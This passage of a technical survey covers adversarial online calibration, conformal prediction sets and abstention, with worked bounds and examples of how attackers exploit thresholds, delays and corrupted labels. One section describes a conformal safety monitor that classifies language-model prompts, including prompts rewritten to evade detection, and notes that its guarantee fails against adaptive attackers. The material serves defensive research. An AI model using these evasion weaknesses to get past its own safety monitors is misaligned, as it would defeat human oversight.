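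Researchers are still working out how quickly the average error can shrink. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) proves that the total error over T rounds (K multiplied by T) can grow slightly more slowly than T^(2/3). It also describes an opponent who fixes every outcome in advance and still forces a total error of order T^0.54389. Ignoring constants, these rates correspond to average errors of about 0.046 and 0.015 after 10,000 rounds. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) gives a computationally efficient forecaster that also beats T^(2/3), and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) gives explicit rates. Despite these improvements, an opponent who sees the current forecast can still keep the average error at 0.5.

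### Judging nearby forecasts together

The ordinary calibration score is computed separately for each distinct forecast, even for forecasts as close as 29.99% and 30.01%. In an example from Foster and Hart, it rained on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. The score is 0.33, which is very poor, even though every forecast was close to 30% and it rained on 90 of the 300 days, or exactly 30%.

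Smooth calibration therefore averages over nearby forecasts before comparing them with outcomes. For each round t, it computes a weighted average outcome ȳ_t and a weighted average forecast p̄_t over all rounds s. One possible weight is

max(0, 1 − |p_s − p_t|/δ),

which is 1 for an identical forecast and falls to 0 at a distance of δ. With δ = 0.05, a forecast of 0.31 has a weight of 0.8 in the average around 0.30. The smooth score is the average of |ȳ_t − p̄_t| over all rounds.

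Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic forecaster can keep this score as small as desired in the long run, even if the opponent sees every forecast first. Against the opponent who follows the 0.5 rule, for example, the forecaster can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%. The event then happens every second day, and all the forecasts are close to 50%.

A gate with a sharp threshold can lose this protection. Suppose the forecast is the probability that the system's answer is right, and the gate acts when the forecast is 0.90 or above. The opponent makes the answer right when the forecast is below 0.90 and wrong otherwise. A forecaster who announces 0.8999 in nine rounds out of ten and 0.9001 in the tenth has an almost perfect smooth score, since nine answers in ten are right. But the gate acts only on the 0.9001 forecasts, and the answers in those rounds are all wrong.

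The operator could make the gate less abrupt, for instance by raising the probability of acting gradually from 0 at a forecast of 0.85 to 1 at 0.95. The gate would then act on about half of the rounds at either forecast, and about 90% of its actions would be right. This again works only if the draw is hidden, so that the opponent has to choose the outcome before learning whether the gate will act.

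Gupta and Ramdas (2022, *Faster online calibration without randomization*) avoid random draws in another way, by letting the forecaster announce a narrow interval such as 49% to 51%. They judge calibration by whichever end is closer to the outcome. If one accepts a small fixed error, the remaining error after T forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for the best random point forecasts.

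### Prediction sets that adjust after every miss

An operator who uses prediction sets can guarantee average coverage, without hiding anything, by changing the threshold after every round. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced this method. The operator in Hu and Su's peer-message experiments instead kept the threshold fixed after calibration.

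The method keeps a working error level α_t, from which the operator computes the threshold for round t. In the nine-score example, lowering this level from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.58 to 0.83. After each round, the operator learns whether the set missed the correct answer (err_t = 1) or contained it (err_t = 0) and updates the level:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target error rate and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. With a target of 0.1, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and makes later sets larger. Each hit raises the level by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

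The level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the operator uses a set with every possible answer, which can't miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the operator uses an empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. Because one step is smaller than γ, the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates gives

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ · Σ_t (α − err_t).

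Dividing by γT and using the limits on α_{T+1} gives the bound

|average of err_t − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT).

With γ = 0.005, a starting level of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side is 0.905/50, or about 1.8 percentage points. The same calculation gives a tighter limit on excess misses. Misses exceed the target rate only if the level ends below its starting point, and the level can fall by at most 0.105. The miss rate is therefore at most 0.105/50, or 0.21 percentage points, above the target, so coverage over the 10,000 rounds is at least 89.79%.

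This derivation doesn't use probability, so it holds for any sequence of hits and misses, including one chosen by an opponent who sees each set first. Unlike a probability forecaster, the operator can rule out a miss, by giving a set that contains every answer. An opponent who causes a miss at every opportunity drives the level down to about 0. From then on, the set contains every answer in nine rounds out of ten and misses in the tenth.

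Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility. A fixed level failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive level kept coverage close to 90%.

### What average coverage leaves open

The bound applies to a long run of rounds, so an attacker can choose when the misses happen. Starting from a level of 0.1, the attacker can cause 23 misses in a row before the sets include every possible answer. An attacker who first supplies 1,800 very easy items, whose correct answers stay in even the smallest sets, raises the level from 0.1 to 1. The next 223 sets can then all miss, yet the miss rate over all 2,023 rounds is only 11%. A step size of 0.05 would limit the run of 223 misses to 23, but the sets would change size more sharply after each miss.

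Average coverage is also a poor guide to any one item. In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out that an operator can reach 90% coverage without looking at the inputs, by giving a set of every possible answer in 90% of rounds and an empty set in the rest. They showed that adaptive conformal inference can behave almost this way. When they ordered stock-market data by nonconformity score, the method gave the complete range of answers on most days.

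The MVP method requires correct coverage within each group of items that the operator has named in advance, and separately for each level of the threshold. The groups may overlap. The requirement for each threshold rules out the trick with complete and empty sets, because complete sets have 100% coverage and empty sets have 0%. An operator can also define a group for each threshold level, containing the items that would get a single answer at that level. The guarantee then applies to roughly the items on which a gate acts.

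MVP works much like the random forecasts above. It records past hits and misses for every combination of group and threshold level, finds two neighbouring thresholds whose errors have opposite signs, and picks one of them at random. The expected coverage error for a combination that has occurred n times shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The proof requires that the scores not cluster too tightly around single values, which the operator can ensure by adding a little noise.

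The opponent has to choose the item and its answer before MVP draws the threshold. As with visible forecasts, an opponent who saw the threshold first could cause a miss whenever it was below 0.5 and a hit whenever it was higher, so coverage at every threshold would be 0% or 100%. An operator whose sets leak in advance can still guarantee average coverage, but not correct coverage at each threshold.

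In one experiment, Bastani and colleagues defined 20 overlapping groups of trading days and added different amounts of noise to them. MVP kept coverage near the target in each group, while adaptive conformal inference did not. But an attacker can concentrate misses on a group that the defender did not define.

### When true labels arrive late or only for some items

Adaptive conformal inference needs no limit on the attack and no list of attacked items, but the operator has to learn after every round whether the prediction set contained the correct answer. Calibrated forecasting has a similar requirement. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) assumes that the forecaster observes every outcome and calls this assumption crucial.

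The answer often arrives late. A lender, for example, may wait months to learn whether a borrower repays. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that if each answer takes τ rounds to arrive, the method splits into τ separate sequences. With τ = 5, for instance, round 6 depends on round 1 and round 7 on round 2. Applying the bound above to each sequence multiplies the possible error by τ. The table gives the results for a target of 0.1, a step size of 0.005 and 10,000 rounds.

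| Rounds until the answer arrives | Longest run of misses from the start | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 10.2% |
| 10 | 230 | 12.1% |
| 100 | 2,300 | 31.0% |

El Halabi and Brandt found in simulations that a delay often matters less if conditions change slowly, because old errors remain informative. An attacker who changes tactics without warning can make old errors uninformative at any time.

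Sometimes the operator never learns whether a forecast was right. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) handles labels that are missing at random by dividing each update by the probability of seeing the label. If the operator sees one label in ten, each one counts ten times. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) also preserves long-run coverage when feedback is irregular. Dividing by the probability requires the operator to know how likely each label is to arrive, and an attacker may influence that likelihood. Suppose fraud victims report misses half as often as other customers confirm hits. The method then settles where misses make up 10% of all reports, although the true miss rate is 18%.

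Reports can also be false. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) bounds the resulting error by adding two terms to the usual bound. One is the difference between the numbers of false hits and false misses, divided by the number of rounds, T. The other depends on how far false reports can push the threshold out of its normal range. If an attacker reports 500 misses as hits over 10,000 rounds, the two terms add 5.5 percentage points to the bound.

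Even random errors in the reports don't cancel out, because hits are much more common than misses. If 10% of reports are wrong, the operator sees a 10% miss rate when there are no misses. If the target miss rate is also 10%, the method therefore keeps enlarging the sets until they almost never miss. One defence the three researchers propose is to ignore a reported miss when the set contained every answer, since such a report must be false. This keeps the threshold from drifting too far, but it can't identify false reports about smaller sets.

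In other systems, the operator sees the correct answer only if it was in the prediction set. For instance, a reviewer who picks from a list may only be able to say that none of the options is right. The update rule of adaptive conformal inference still works, because it uses only hits and misses. But when the set misses, the operator can't tell how much larger it needed to be. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) presents a method that picks thresholds at random from a list and learns which ones work best. Its long-run guarantee holds against an opponent who responds to the operator's past choices.

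### Labels only for escalated items

When a gate escalates some items to human reviewers, often only those items get labels, which can mislead an operator who keeps adjusting the threshold. Suppose the gate escalates half of all items and acts on the other half. The prediction sets contain the correct answer for 98% of the escalated items, and the gate is right on 70% of the items it acts on, so overall coverage is 84%. An operator who updates the threshold using only escalated items sees a 2% miss rate, concludes that the sets are too large, and shrinks them. The gate then acts on even more items.

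*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by escalating at random. In each round, with a small probability ε, a human supplies the answer and the system makes no prediction. Otherwise the system issues a prediction set and gets no feedback on whether the set was right. The randomly escalated items are a fair sample of all items, including those on which the system is confident. Each answer shows which thresholds would have worked in that round, and the method divides this result by ε to make up for the rounds without answers.

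They set ε to T^(−1/3). For a list of M thresholds and a chosen parameter β, expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where every question to a human counts as a miss. With 32 thresholds and 10,000 rounds, the method asks about 4.6% of the items, but the guarantee is 22 percentage points below β. With a million rounds, it asks about 1% of them, and the guarantee is 4.7 points below β. The operator thus needs few labels but a long time.

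Skalse and colleagues tested the method as a safety monitor that sorts prompts to a language model into 14 categories, one safe and 13 harmful. The underlying classifier was 59% accurate on prompts rewritten to avoid detection and 79% accurate on ordinary prompts. Adaptive conformal inference, which saw every label, produced smaller prediction sets at the same coverage. Skalse and colleagues describe the difference in set size as surprisingly small, given that their method saw only about 5% of the labels.

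The guarantee assumes that the attacker fixes the whole sequence of items before the first round. The attacker may know the classifier and the algorithm, but can't respond to what the system does. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone who chooses each prompt after seeing which earlier ones got through. Skalse and colleagues leave open whether the method can be extended to such attackers.

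### Abstaining when an attacker adds inputs

An operator who can't get labels for every item may still know what ordinary inputs look like. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies how much this knowledge helps. In the paper's game, honest inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, and an attacker can add any number of others. One unknown rule labels every input, so the attacker, unlike the fraud ring, can't choose the correct answer.

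The system answers yes or no, or abstains. Goel and colleagues penalize every wrong answer, but they penalize an abstention only when the input did not come from an attacker.

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is yes above some unknown cutoff. The labels so far show that the cutoff lies between 0.40 and 0.44. An attacker can keep submitting numbers inside this gap, and a system that had to answer could keep making mistakes indefinitely. A system that abstains inside the gap never answers incorrectly. Honest inputs rarely fall there once the system has seen enough of them, so it abstains on honest inputs at most 2 log T times in T rounds, or about 18 times in 10,000 rounds.

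For more complicated rules, a system that abstains whenever there is any doubt can end up abstaining on almost everything. Goel and colleagues therefore measure how much the system still has to learn by the probability that k fresh honest inputs could still have every possible combination of labels, given the answers seen so far. For each new input, the system calculates how much of this probability would remain after a yes and after a no. If at least 60% would remain in both cases, it abstains, because this rarely happens with honest inputs. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more of the probability. If that answer is wrong, the probability falls by at least 40%, so the system can make only a limited number of mistakes.

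The result depends on the VC dimension d of the set of possible rules, which is the largest number of inputs that these rules can label in every possible way. Over T rounds, a system that knows the honest distribution makes at most d² log T mistakes on average and wrongly abstains at most 6d times. With d = 3 and T = 10,000, the limits are 83 mistakes and 18 wrongful abstentions, however many inputs the attacker adds.

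The same guarantee holds if the system learns the correct answers only for inputs on which it acted. It needs those answers because it learns from its mistakes. A gate with human review usually provides answers only for inputs on which the system abstained, so automatic actions still need to be checked even when the honest distribution is known.

The guarantees are much weaker when the system doesn't know the distribution. Yu and Blanchard (2026) prove in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* that, for some rules with d = 1 and any a between 0 and 1, any system can face an attacker who causes, on average, at least T^a/32 mistakes or at least T^(1−a)/2 wrongful abstentions over T rounds. With a = 1/2 and a million rounds, that is at least 31 mistakes or at least 500 wrongful abstentions. A system that knew the distribution would make at most 14 mistakes and 6 wrongful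 abstentions.

Yu and Blanchard also give a method that works for any set of rules with finite VC dimension without knowing the distribution, if the attacker chooses the added inputs in advance. Over T rounds, it can keep both kinds of error to about T^(3/4), ignoring constants and logarithms, which is 1,000 in 10,000 rounds. They prove similar results against an attacker who reacts to the system's answers for some sets of rules, including linear classifiers. It is still not known whether this is possible for every set with finite VC dimension.

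An operator could estimate the honest distribution from unlabelled inputs, which usually cost much less than labelled ones. But the inputs have to come from a source the attacker couldn't influence, such as records from before the system opened to the public. If the estimate includes the attacker's inputs, the system may treat them as ordinary and answer when it should abstain.
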